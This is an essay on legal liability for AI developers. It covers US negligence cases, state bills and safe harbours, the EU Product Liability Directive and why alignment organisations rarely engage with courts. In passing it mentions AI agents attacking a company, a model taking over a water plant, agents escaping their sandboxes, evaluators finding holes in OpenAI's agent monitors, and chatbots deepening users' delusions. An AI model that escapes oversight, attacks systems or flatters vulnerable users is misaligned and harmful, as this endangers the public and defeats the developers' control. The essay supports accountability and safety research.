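NIST told organisations to apply the framework "as best suits their needs", and its supplement contains about 200 suggested actions, so a court is unlikely to treat each of them as a minimum. Legislators can give the framework a definite legal effect, as Texas did in a 2025 law that offers companies a defence against the state's claims if they substantially comply with the supplement. Kierans and colleagues also rely on the commitments that leading developers made to the White House in 2023, but the developers mentioned the framework only as an example of a forum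 for developing shared standards and did not promise to follow it.

The tugboat comparison is also weak on causation. Hand had evidence that a working radio would have kept the barges in shelter. A missing written plan does not by itself cause a poisoning, so a claimant would have to show that the developer would have used a plan in time to prevent it. Proving a breach would not be enough to make the company liable for the harm that followed.

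The argument has become stronger since 2025. SB 53 now requires large developers to document how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, which showed that a frontier developer can do so. A claimant today would do better to rely on those facts and use NIST's guidance as support.

### Bills that would widen liability

Rhode Island's S0358, a 2025 bill, comes close to strict liability. As AI Frontiers describes it, a developer would be liable for injuries to non-users if the AI's conduct would have been negligent or intentional in a human, even if the developer had been very careful. If a claim depended on a state of mind, such as intent, the court would presume that the AI had it unless the developer showed otherwise. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule also compares the model's behaviour with a person's, but it would let a developer avoid liability by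 proving that it took reasonable care. S0358 would not allow that defence, so research on precautions would matter much less.

The federal AI LEAD Act would affect more cases. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. That would settle whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, a question on which the San Francisco families' strict liability claims depend. Claimants would still need research to show that a danger was known or that a safer design was feasible. States could keep their own stronger protections.

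### Safe harbours

Other bills would create safe harbours, which protect developers that meet certain conditions. The simplest is SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. It applies to AI disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion of property damage. A developer would not be liable for such a disaster if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, had followed the protocol before release, and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. The bill lists the topics the protocol must cover but sets no minimum standard for its precautions.

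A developer could thus write a weak protocol, be negligent by any ordinary test in following it, and owe the victims nothing. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI supported the bill and that Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The water-plant attack injured too few people for the bill to apply. If it had seriously injured 100 people, the developer would have lost the bill's protection by breaking its own protocol, but could have kept it by never promising to run the test.

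Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and wants the private bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance. In an earlier Hyperdimensional essay, *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he argued that liability alone gives companies only a weak reason to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme losses.

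California's SB 813 would have put a similar idea into law. According to AI Frontiers, the bill as proposed would have shielded developers that complied with third-party standards. Fathom, the policy group where Ball was then a fellow, supported it.

Certification has advantages over a jury's verdict. A certifying body could require a new safeguard within months of its publication and tell every developer exactly what it expected. The main danger is that developers would choose the least demanding body. Ball proposes government oversight and other safeguards against this, but they would depend on officials noticing that a standard had weakened. Today an injured person can ask a jury to find that a whole industry has lagged behind, as the tug owners had, but a complete shield from liability would remove that check in the cases it covered.

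There could be many such cases. The Tumbler Ridge families' claims are about a user's violence, so OpenAI would probably have been protected from them if it had been certified. The Raines' claim would depend on whether a suicidal teenager who talks to a chatbot is misusing it, and OpenAI already contends that this is misuse.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress can pre-empt, or override, state law. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI rules as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a federal statute overriding the state frontier AI laws.

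Whether a future statute would also stop tort suits could depend on a few words. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the US Supreme Court let a man sue an engine maker after a boat's propeller killed his wife. The federal boating statute displaced any state "law or regulation" on boat equipment, which the Court read as leaving common-law claims alone. But in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court barred a patient's claim over a burst catheter because the federal medical device statute displaced state "requirements", which it read as including tort duties. The catheter had gone through a rigorous federal approval process, whereas no federal agency approves frontier models. A statute that displaced state "requirements" for AI without setting its own could therefore leave developers with no standard of care to meet.

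### Who writes the standard

| Scheme | Who decides what is careful enough | How a new safety finding would count | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | A court, using the bill's four considerations | By showing the court what a rigorous developer would have done | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | Each developer in its framework, with courts deciding separately in tort cases | By persuading the developer, or through an expert in court | California's in force; New York's from January 2027; Illinois's from January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
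| Rhode Island's S0358 | The legislature, by comparing the AI's conduct with a human's | Mostly as evidence of causation | No enactment reported |
| AI LEAD Act | Federal judges and juries | By showing a known danger or a feasible safer design | No enactment reported |
| SB 3444 | Each developer in its protocol | By persuading the developer before release | No enactment reported |
| Ball's plan and SB 813 | Approved private bodies | By persuading a certifying body | Ball's plan is a proposal; no enactment of SB 813 reported |

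The AI LEAD Act will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. California's two-year session ended on 30 November, so a legislator would have to reintroduce SB 813.

Under the enacted laws, new research is slow to affect developers' frameworks. SB 53 asks developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A paper's recommendations become part of these only once a standards body or most of the industry adopts them. In an ordinary negligence case, by contrast, a claimant's expert can argue that a careful developer would have acted on the paper at once.

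A complete safe harbour would close that second route for the claims it covered. Researchers would then have to persuade the certifying bodies, or under SB 3444 the developer, before an injury occurred, because no jury would later consider whether the standard had been too low.

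## The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The new American laws leave courts to decide whether a developer took reasonable care. In the European Union (EU), the maker of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes even if the maker was careful, so someone injured by an AI product often doesn't have to prove carelessness. This rule dates from 1985, but lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software. The EU's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) confirms that it does and makes defects easier to prove. It also keeps a defence for makers who can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, and whether that defence succeeds could depend on safety research.

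### When the new rules apply

The directive applies to products first supplied in the EU on or after 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December 2026", which would have meant that products first supplied on that day were covered by neither the old directive nor the new one. The EU corrected the mistake in May 2026.

Products already on the market stay under the 1985 directive, but a chatbot comes under the new rules if a software update or its own continued learning substantially modifies it, because the law then treats it as a new product. Unless other safety rules define the term, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also makes the danger greater or different in kind. Putting a new model behind an existing chatbot could qualify, but an update that only made the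 chatbot safer would not.

The 27 member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many were slow to start. The first adopted its law around the start of 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*. By June, several countries, including Germany and Finland, had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, from summer 2026, describes Austria, Estonia and France as still preparing theirs and reports no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

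In a country that misses the deadline, a claimant generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. Judges there must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the claimant may be able to sue the state for failing to act.

### Who can claim, and for what

Any individual harmed by a defective product, including a bystander, can claim compensation. Companies cannot, although an insurer that has compensated a victim can take over the victim's claim. If the developer is based outside the EU, as most frontier developers are, the claimant can also sue the product's importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU.

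The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. A user who develops psychosis could therefore claim without a physical injury, which is much harder in an American negligence case. The directive also covers damage to property, unless the owner used it only for work, and the loss of data not used for work. It does not cover purely economic loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination. The victim of a dishonest AI sales agent would have no claim, and neither would Hugging Face, as a company, for the attack by OpenAI's agents.

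Under the directive, software is a product even if users only access it online, and AI developers count as manufacturers. OpenAI could not use the argument it made in San Francisco, that ChatGPT is a service. But the EU does not treat information as a product, and developers are likely to rely on that exception. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), the European Court of Justice held that harmful health advice in a column did not make the newspaper a defective product. A claimant suing an AI developer could reply that the defect lies in the system that wrote the advice. Judge Conway drew a similar distinction in *Garcia*, but Goldman's objection that a chatbot's design is hard to separate from its words applies here too.

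Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. It is less clear whether the exemption applies when a company gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services.

### How a court decides whether a product is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The judge decides what the public is entitled to expect, which may be more or less than people actually expect. The judge must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable uses, the needs of the intended users, and the product's ability to keep learning after its release.

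Several of these rules would help a family like the Raines. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a developer cannot use its terms of service to exclude liability. But the court may reduce the compensation if the victim was partly at fault. Another rule would help OpenAI. The release of a better product does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective, so GPT-5's lower rate of sycophancy would not be enough to prove that GPT-4o was defective.

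The claimant does not have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. In the High Court's *A & Others v National Blood Authority & Others* (2001), people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions sued the English blood authorities under the 1985 rules. Mr Justice Burton held that the blood was defective whether or not the authorities could have done more to prevent the infections. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about an artificial hip, another High Court judge thought that the ease of removing a risk could sometimes be relevant. If European courts follow Burton, research on safeguards will matter less than it does under California's risk-benefit test, and research that documents failures will matter more.

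The directive also removes an argument that OpenAI could use in the shooting cases. Under the directive, a third party's act that contributes to the harm does not reduce the developer's liability. The victims would still have to prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect helped to cause the attack.

### Disclosure and presumptions

American claimants can demand a defendant's internal documents before trial, but courts in many European countries have much narrower powers to order this. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order may require the developer to compile new documents from its records or to present technical material in a form a judge can follow. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example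 by limiting who may attend a hearing. The developer can ask for the claimant's evidence on similar terms.

The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The court presumes some of these in certain situations, but the developer can rebut each presumption.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
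| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and such a defect typically causes this kind of damage | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

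The last presumption could matter most for AI. The European Union gives machine learning as an example of the complexity that can make proof too difficult. A claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its role in the harm, is likely, and does not have to explain how the model works internally. This greatly lowers the burden of proof in countries such as Germany, where courts ordinarily require near certainty.

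The rule on obvious malfunctions resembles the one Ramakrishnan proposes for American negligence law. The EU's example is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A chatbot that encourages a user to die might also qualify. But a developer could argue that the malfunction is less obvious when it is one reply among thousands, in a conversation the user helped to steer.

These rules would help the victims in the water-plant example, who were likely to lose in California because the skipped test had only a 43 per cent chance of preventing the poisoning. In Europe they would have to show that a model able to take over a water plant for a criminal was less safe than the public was entitled to expect, and that the model caused the poisoning. They would not need to prove anything about the test.

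### The development-risk defence

Once a claimant has proved a defect, damage and a causal link, the developer can still escape liability through the development-risk defence. To do so, it must prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

A court would first define the defect precisely, since "the model can cause harm" is too vague for anyone to say when it became discoverable. It would then decide which period's knowledge counts. The 1985 directive counted only knowledge available when the manufacturer put the product into circulation. The new directive adds the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control, which for a developer lasts as long as it can supply updates. The directive joins the two periods with "or", so a developer might argue that it need only show the defect was undiscoverable at launch.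 The preamble does not settle the point. Its explanation of the defence mentions only the period of control, which suggests that a developer must keep up with research for as long as it can update the model. But a later passage, on countries that exclude the defence, gives both periods, again joined by "or".

Next, the court would identify the most advanced knowledge accessible during that period. Finally, it would decide whether someone with that knowledge could have found the defect. The developer's own ignorance is irrelevant at every stage, and any remaining doubt counts against the developer because it has the burden of proof.

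*Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997) is the European Court of Justice's leading ruling on what counts as knowledge. British law allowed the defence if a producer of similar products could not have been "expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission complained that this turned strict liability back into negligence, because a company could escape liability by taking its industry's standard precautions.

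The court agreed with much of the Commission's reading of the directive. Producers are judged against the state of knowledge, "including the most advanced level of such knowledge", rather than industry practice, and are presumed to have that knowledge. But the knowledge must have been accessible when the producer put the product into circulation. The Commission still lost because it had not shown that British judges would interpret their law in conflict with the directive.

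Giuseppe Tesauro, the Advocate General who advised the court, explained both halves of this test. He thought a risk becomes foreseeable as soon as "one isolated opinion" in the scientific world identifies it. But he did not think a European manufacturer should be liable because a researcher in Manchuria had described the defect in a Chinese-language journal that did not circulate outside the region. The court did not expressly adopt either point, but the parties in the blood case accepted both as law.

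The Manchurian journal is a poor example today because anyone can find and translate such a paper within seconds, as a lawyer pointed out in a 2019 article published by Mondaq. It is harder to pick out the valid findings from the many papers that nobody has reviewed or replicated. Unpublished research kept inside a company's laboratory, which Burton suggested in 2001, is a better example.

The European test is far less favourable to developers than California's rule on failure to warn, because a single paper might defeat the defence in Europe, while California's rule disregards minority scientific views.

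### A paper on an open archive

Suppose that in January 2027 researchers post a paper on an open archive. They tested three chatbots that remember past conversations and were trained on users' ratings, and found that after several hundred messages all three sometimes start to confirm a user's delusions. In June a developer who has not read the paper releases another chatbot of this kind in the EU. That autumn a user becomes psychotic, and a court later finds that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused the illness.

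The paper would probably defeat the defence. Anyone could read it, and it described the kind of model the developer was about to sell. Nobody had shown that this particular model had the defect, but the developer could have repeated the test and found out. The lack of peer review might affect how much weight the judge gave the paper, but no rule would exclude it.

If other researchers had tried to replicate the result and failed, the developer would have a better argument that the paper was a false alarm and did not count as knowledge. But the court considers the defence only after finding that the defect was real, so the paper will look right in hindsight. The size of the failed studies also matters. If the defect appears in one long conversation in 50, a team that runs 20 conversations has a 67 per cent chance of missing it, and two such teams have a 45 per cent chance of both missing it,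 while a team that runs 100 has a 13 per cent chance. Two small failed replications would therefore be weak evidence that the defect was undiscoverable, but several large ones might allow the defence to succeed.

A paper of doubtful relevance would help the claimant less. If it showed only that small models agree with wrong answers in arithmetic, the developer could fairly say that it did not reveal a danger of psychosis. The claimant might reply that existing testing methods could have found the danger even if no paper had described it. Because a defect can be discoverable before anyone discovers it, a published method for simulating long conversations with vulnerable users could damage the developer's case as much as a published result.

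Unpublished results are the closest modern equivalent of the Manchurian journal. If a competitor had found the failure by a secret method and told nobody, the developer could probably still use the defence. But if the developer's own staff had found it using ordinary methods, the company could hardly prove that the failure was undiscoverable, and the claimant could ask the court to order disclosure of the tests. A developer therefore has little to gain in court by hiding a failure it has already found. If it publishes the failure, it may also deprive its competitors of the defence.

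If the paper appeared in August, after the launch but before the illness, the old directive would have protected the developer. Under the new one, the developer would lose the defence if courts count the whole period of control, because it could still update the chatbot in August.

### Finding a defect and fixing it

The developer in this example might say that it knew of the problem but nobody had found a way to fix it. That would not help, because the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not whether anyone could have fixed it.

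The High Court read the defence narrowly in the blood case. The authorities knew that some donated blood carried hepatitis C, but for part of the period they had no test that could identify the infected bags. They argued that the defence should cover them because they could not discover the defect in any particular bag. The court held that once the danger in blood generally was known, a producer who kept supplying it did so at its own risk.

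Germany's Federal Court of Justice was equally strict in 1995 about a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack. The court rejected the defence even though the factory had seven inspections and the latest technology. In 1999 an Amsterdam court heard a claim by a patient who had caught HIV from donated blood that the available tests could not have identified as infected. It held that the blood was defective but allowed the defence.

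If courts follow the English and German rulings, developers will have no development-risk defence for many familiar failures of language models. Researchers have shown for years that models flatter users and invent facts, and that users can get around their safety training with prompts. No known method removes these faults completely, but anyone in the field can discover them.

Developers would then have to argue that their models were not defective. In the blood case, both sides accepted that the public cannot complain about the obvious dangers of a knife or of alcohol. A developer might similarly argue that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. This argument is plausible for a wrong date in a history essay, but much less so for a chatbot that deepens a user's delusions, because few users know of that danger and a warning in small print would not make the product safe.

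### Countries that can exclude the defence

A member state that already excludes the development-risk defence may keep its rule if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence for all products under the 1985 directive. Other countries excluded it only for certain products, such as food and medicines in Spain and products derived from the human body in France. In a country that keeps a complete exclusion, the developer would be liable even if the defect had been undiscoverable, so the paper on the open archive would not affect this part of the case.

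Any member state may also introduce a new exclusion, but only for specific categories of product and if it is proportionate and serves the public interest. The state must notify the Commission and may have to wait six months. A government could try to introduce an exclusion for companion chatbots, for example. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that the national drafts already differed on the defence, and warned that claimants may choose where to sue based on these differences.

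### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue over AI under national fault-based rules, which resemble negligence. It would have given them easier access to evidence and, in some cases, a presumption that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). People can still bring fault-based claims, but under each country's ordinary rules of proof.

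The withdrawal matters most for companies harmed by AI and for accidents during testing. A model that a developer tests only in California has probably not entered the EU market, so the new product rules would not cover a break-in by that model at a European firm. Firms could not claim under those rules anyway. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, describes members of the European Parliament raising this gap after the agent incidents of 2026. In October, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, and a Green member wanted them to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act, its main AI law.

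## What alignment organisations say about courts

Courts in Europe and America may have to determine when a developer could first have discovered a danger, and alignment research could help them decide. But alignment organisations rarely mention courts in their theories of change, which explain how they expect their work to reduce the risks of AI.

### Eight organisations and their plans

The eight organisations in the table are well known in the field but are not a representative sample. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) gives the most detailed account. METR describes its mission on a web page. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their developers, does the same in *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*. FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, lists its programmes in *FAR.AI is an AI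 security research and adoption non-profit*, and Transluce set out its plans in a founding letter. The other three are the UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government; Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models; and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

| Organisation | Routes it names | Courts, liability or testimony |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Evidence and early warnings for the public, governments and companies | Not mentioned |
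| Apollo Research | Audits of developers, regulation, public messages about risk | Liability, as a danger of auditing; testimony, to the US Senate |
| Redwood Research | Research that developers adopt, advice to companies and governments | Not mentioned |
| FAR.AI | Field-building, adoption by developers, public safety rankings, advice to governments | Not mentioned |
| Transluce | Open tools for public oversight, then work with developers and governments | Not mentioned |
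| UK AI Security Institute | Evidence for governments, help with developers' safeguards | Not mentioned |
| Goodfire | Tools for understanding and designing models | Not mentioned |
| Center for AI Safety | Research, field-building, advocacy | Liability, in a 2023 paper |

An organisation whose mission statement does not mention courts may never have considered them, or may have left them out because mission statements are short.

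The Center for AI Safety comes closest to endorsing this route. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by its director, Dan Hendrycks, and two colleagues, recommends that companies bear legal liability for what their AI systems do, possibly without proof of fault. The center's sister organisation co-sponsored SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have imposed a duty of reasonable care. But Hendrycks and his colleagues were recommending a law, not presenting their own experiments as evidence for a trial.

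Apollo Research treats lawsuits as a risk. In 2023 it warned that developers might use auditors as "legal shields" after an accident, and that auditors might need money for legal costs if a developer objected to an audit. It had few examples to consider then, almost a year before the first chatbot-death lawsuit. That does not explain why Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) covers research, monitoring software, policy work and a new Washington office but not courts. Two months earlier, a Los Angeles jury had found Meta and Google liable in a case that depended heavily on research.

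METR aims to publish evidence about what AI systems can do, "the associated risks, and the effectiveness of mitigations", which covers much of what a claimant needs to prove in a negligence case. It may also have influenced the standard of care already. METR prototyped the idea that developers should strengthen their safeguards as they measure more dangerous capabilities, and many developers have since adopted policies based on it. California's legislature called this kind of safety framework an industry best practice.

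Other organisations could influence courts in the same indirect way, even without planning for litigation. Transluce uses its tools to "set industry standards for evaluation", according to 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, *3b1b Talent*. FAR.AI's public rankings could help a claimant show that a competitor's model was safer, though a ranking designed only to embarrass companies may leave out details that a court would need.

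### Groups that do go to court

The Berkman Klein Center's *Impact Litigation for Safe AI* (2026) describes Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) as the first nonprofit to pursue safe AI development through impact litigation, which means lawsuits chosen to change the law or an industry's behaviour. LASST's president, Tyler Whitmer, spent more than 15 years as a commercial litigator and is one of the lawyers in the November 2026 suit against five frontier developers.

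In lawsuits over the origins of COVID-19, LASST organised virologists, epidemiologists and public health experts to file amicus briefs, in which people outside a case advise the court. The briefs argued for outcomes that would deter dangerously irresponsible research on pathogens. In another case, LASST and 28 scholars and civil society groups defended a California law that makes AI developers publish a summary of their training data. According to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the law requires only a general description of the data, but xAI argues that even this violates its right to free speech.

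Alignment researchers could also use amicus briefs to help a judge decide whether a developer owes a duty of care. In the shooting cases, for example, a brief could explain how well companies can detect planned violence. A brief is not evidence and cannot prove what happened to a particular claimant. The researchers who signed it would not have to testify, but the judge might give it less weight for that reason.

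Tech Justice Law, which helped bring *Garcia* and several of the ChatGPT cases, employs lawyers, technologists and policy advocates. In May 2026 it published a framework for remedies that courts could order in social media and chatbot cases. A judge who finds a chatbot defective may have to order a design change, and will need evidence of which changes work. The Center for Humane Technology, which advised Garcia's lawyers, lists litigation as part of its strategy.

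The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) works mostly through research, policy advice and training. LawAI (2026) describes its task as turning technical developments into legally sound policy options that institutions could realistically carry out. Its events include a workshop on designing AI systems to follow the law. According to LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, it grew out of a project to find the most important subjects for legal research, which considered pandemic preparedness among others before settling on AI.

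Weil has made the most direct appeal to technical researchers. He asked METR and Apollo to estimate catastrophic risk for his punitive damages proposal, and told the podcast AXRP that insurers could use model evaluations to set premiums. In the comments on *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he explained that he was offering help with funding. When Ammann shared his series on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, the only comment asked whether it was "one of those ideas that's so obviously good it's rarely discussed".

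Comments are a poor measure of interest, but neither METR nor Apollo lists the estimation work Weil asked for among its current priorities. One reason may be that the damages he proposes are not yet law. But Weil points out in a commentary published by LawAI that other ways of reducing AI risk also depend on such estimates, so the research would be useful even if no court used his formula.

### Why the others rarely mention courts

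None of the eight organisations gives a reason in these statements. Some explanations have better support than others.

The slowness of courts only partly explains why alignment organisations are silent about them. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that courts are slow, and METR fears that a crisis could unfold "too quickly for people to respond once danger is obvious". A group that shares this fear has good reason to take its results to companies and governments first. But legislation can take years too, and a company may change its product soon after someone sues.

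Evaluators' dependence on developers is also well documented. Apollo admitted in 2023 that an auditor with a few large customers has "a clear incentive to become sycophantic" towards them. METR accepts no money from AI companies, but the companies give it access to models and large amounts of free use. Transluce's *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI* puts the organisation's earned revenue at about 20 per cent of its funding. A critic who has worked with the campaign group ControlAI argues in *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* that evaluators are not independent of AI companies, and that their work relieves companies of the burden of proving their products safe.

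The critic's charge is too broad if it means that evaluators avoid embarrassing developers. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Still, a company might tolerate a critical report more readily than testimony for the people suing it. Evaluators could reasonably fear losing access, but no public evidence shows that this fear has stopped any of them from taking part in a court case.

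The case for blaming funders is weaker. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)* records $150,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, whereas *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announces commitments from several funders. These figures aren't fairly comparable, because the first is a single grant and the second is the total for a much larger organisation that runs experiments. Some funders also seem open to legal work. The MacArthur Foundation's *Oversight to Advance a People-Centered Future with AI* includes enforcing accountability mechanisms in its strategy, though this could mean enforcement by regulators as much as by courts.

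Lack of legal training probably mattered more in the past. Weil told AXRP that he had known about AI risk for over a decade but thought of it as a technical problem. When he joined a summer fellowship on AI risk in 2023, he was the only lawyer among about 15 to 20 people. *What Lawyers Can Do for AI Safety*, written by a barrister, argues that the field still needs many more lawyers. But the supply is growing, and LawAI received nearly ten times as many applications for its research fellowships in 2025 as in 2024. Apollo contributed a chapter to a commentary on the EU's AI Act, so a lack of legal expertise cannot explain why it says nothing about courts.

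Speed and dependence therefore look like the best explanations, and both would apply even if every researcher had a law degree.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators now have much better access to the facts a court would want. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, which make up half of the organisations in the table. The four may publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

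These reports could be strong evidence of what a company knew. As with the Illinois audits, a claimant might have to call the evaluator as a witness to prove a report's findings, but the report alone could show that the company had received a warning. If an agent later escaped through a vulnerability that METR and Redwood found, a claimant could use their report to show that OpenAI knew of it by October 2026.

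Delaying publication would not change what OpenAI knew, but it could help other developers in court, because they can hardly learn from a report that nobody outside OpenAI has seen.

Apollo Research's *About Apollo* lists a framework for assessments that check a developer's specific claims and report the results publicly. Such reports could be particularly useful to Florida and the eight other states suing OpenAI, because the states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims. For example, if a company had advertised that its monitors stop nearly all escapes and an evaluator found that they stop half, the evaluator would have tested the statement in dispute.

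Developers can also use the reports, since a favourable review would help a company show that it took care. Apollo feared this when it wrote about legal shields. How much a review helps should depend on what the evaluators examined, because a review of one section of a risk report is weak evidence about the rest of the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies face less rigorous outside scrutiny than many other industries do.

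Confidentiality agreements may keep evaluators from volunteering what they know, but they generally do not excuse evaluators from complying with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. Federal judges can protect experts from having to reveal studies that neither side requested, but this protection may not cover an evaluator whom the developer invited in. Someone who comes forward without a subpoena faces a greater legal risk. AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, describes a LASST fund that can pay their legal costs.

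Researchers with no connection to a lawsuit can also receive a subpoena. Tobacco companies defending cancer claims demanded the data behind I.J. Selikoff's studies of asbestos workers, some of which had helped Clarence Borel's widow. In *In re American Tobacco* (1989), the Second Circuit ordered the institutions that held the data to turn it over with identifying details removed. An alignment group could face a similar demand for its transcripts and internal messages, which would be expensive for a small nonprofit.

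### Whether liability discourages companies from studying their products

The main objection to involving courts, which Ramakrishnan raises, is that liability discourages companies from testing their own products. Some companies have responded this way. In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler described how the company closed a laboratory in 1984 after its scientists found that rats would press a lever for nicotine. The company worried, among other things, that this research could hurt it in lawsuits. In October 2025 a trial judge in Washington, DC, found evidence that Meta's lawyers had advised staff to limit or remove research findings about harm to teenagers to reduce the company's liability.

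There is less evidence about AI developers. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had begun requiring researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying certain sensitive subjects, including some in AI. Timnit Gebru says Google fired her that month over a paper on language models. Neither episode shows that Google was worried about tort claims. But two months after the Raines sued OpenAI, the company published its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, so a lawsuit can also give a company a reason to publish.

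Hiding research can hurt a company in court. Judge Kessler ruled that Philip Morris and other cigarette makers had committed fraud, relying partly on research the companies had suppressed. A Washington judge held that attorney-client privilege did not protect Meta's messages.

The standard reply to the objection is that, as in *Borel*, ignorance is no defence if a careful company would have discovered the danger. The strength of this reply depends on how likely the claimant is to prove that a careful company would have discovered it.

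Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its product has a defect that would lead to $100 million of claims. A test would cost $1 million and a repair $5 million. Testing and repairing any defect has an expected cost of $2 million. If the developer does not test, its expected cost is $20 million multiplied by the chance that claimants could prove it should have found the defect. Testing is cheaper if that chance is above 10 per cent.

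Now suppose the defect cannot be repaired, and the developer would have to withdraw the product at a cost of $60 million. The expected cost of testing rises to $13 million, and testing is cheaper only if the claimants' chance is above 65 per cent. The objection is therefore strongest when a defect is expensive to fix, which may be true of the most serious alignment problems. In either case, a developer that does not know about a defect is less likely to face punitive damages.

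Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic. They use examples from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that transparency reduces the liability of responsible developers. But in some of these industries, the law gives special protection to people who report problems. A 2005 federal law, for example, lets American hospitals send certain safety analyses to approved organisations without having to give them to patients who sue, although those patients can still obtain ordinary medical records. Similar protection would make AI developers less afraid to test. It would also deprive families like the Raines of the internal results they most need, so a legislature that adopted it should at least let claimants obtain the raw logs and incident records.

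Independent research can reduce the problem without a new law. In the second example, an outside group could raise the claimants' chance above 65 per cent by publishing a cheap test for the defect.

### How to make a finding more useful in court

A researcher can help courts without joining a lawsuit or choosing a side. Suppose a team builds a monitor that detects agents trying to leave their restricted environment, and reports only that it catches 92 per cent of attempts. A jury could not tell from that figure whether a careful company would have used the monitor.

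It would help a great deal if the team also reported how many attempts it tested, how often the monitor interrupts harmless tasks and how much it costs per task. If the team tested 100 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 85 to 96 per cent. Suppose the monitor also interrupts 0.3 per cent of harmless tasks and costs a fifth of a cent per task. A company whose agents carry out a billion tasks a year would then pay $2 million and have 3 million harmless tasks interrupted. An expert could compare that burden with the harm the monitor would prevent.

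The team should record when others could first have used the method, which may be months after the paper appeared if the code came out later. It should also give the exact version of each model, list the safeguards that were switched on, and keep the full transcripts in case the developer withdraws the model before a trial, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. If the team tested the monitor only on a small model trained to misbehave, it should say so prominently, because the defence will point it out.

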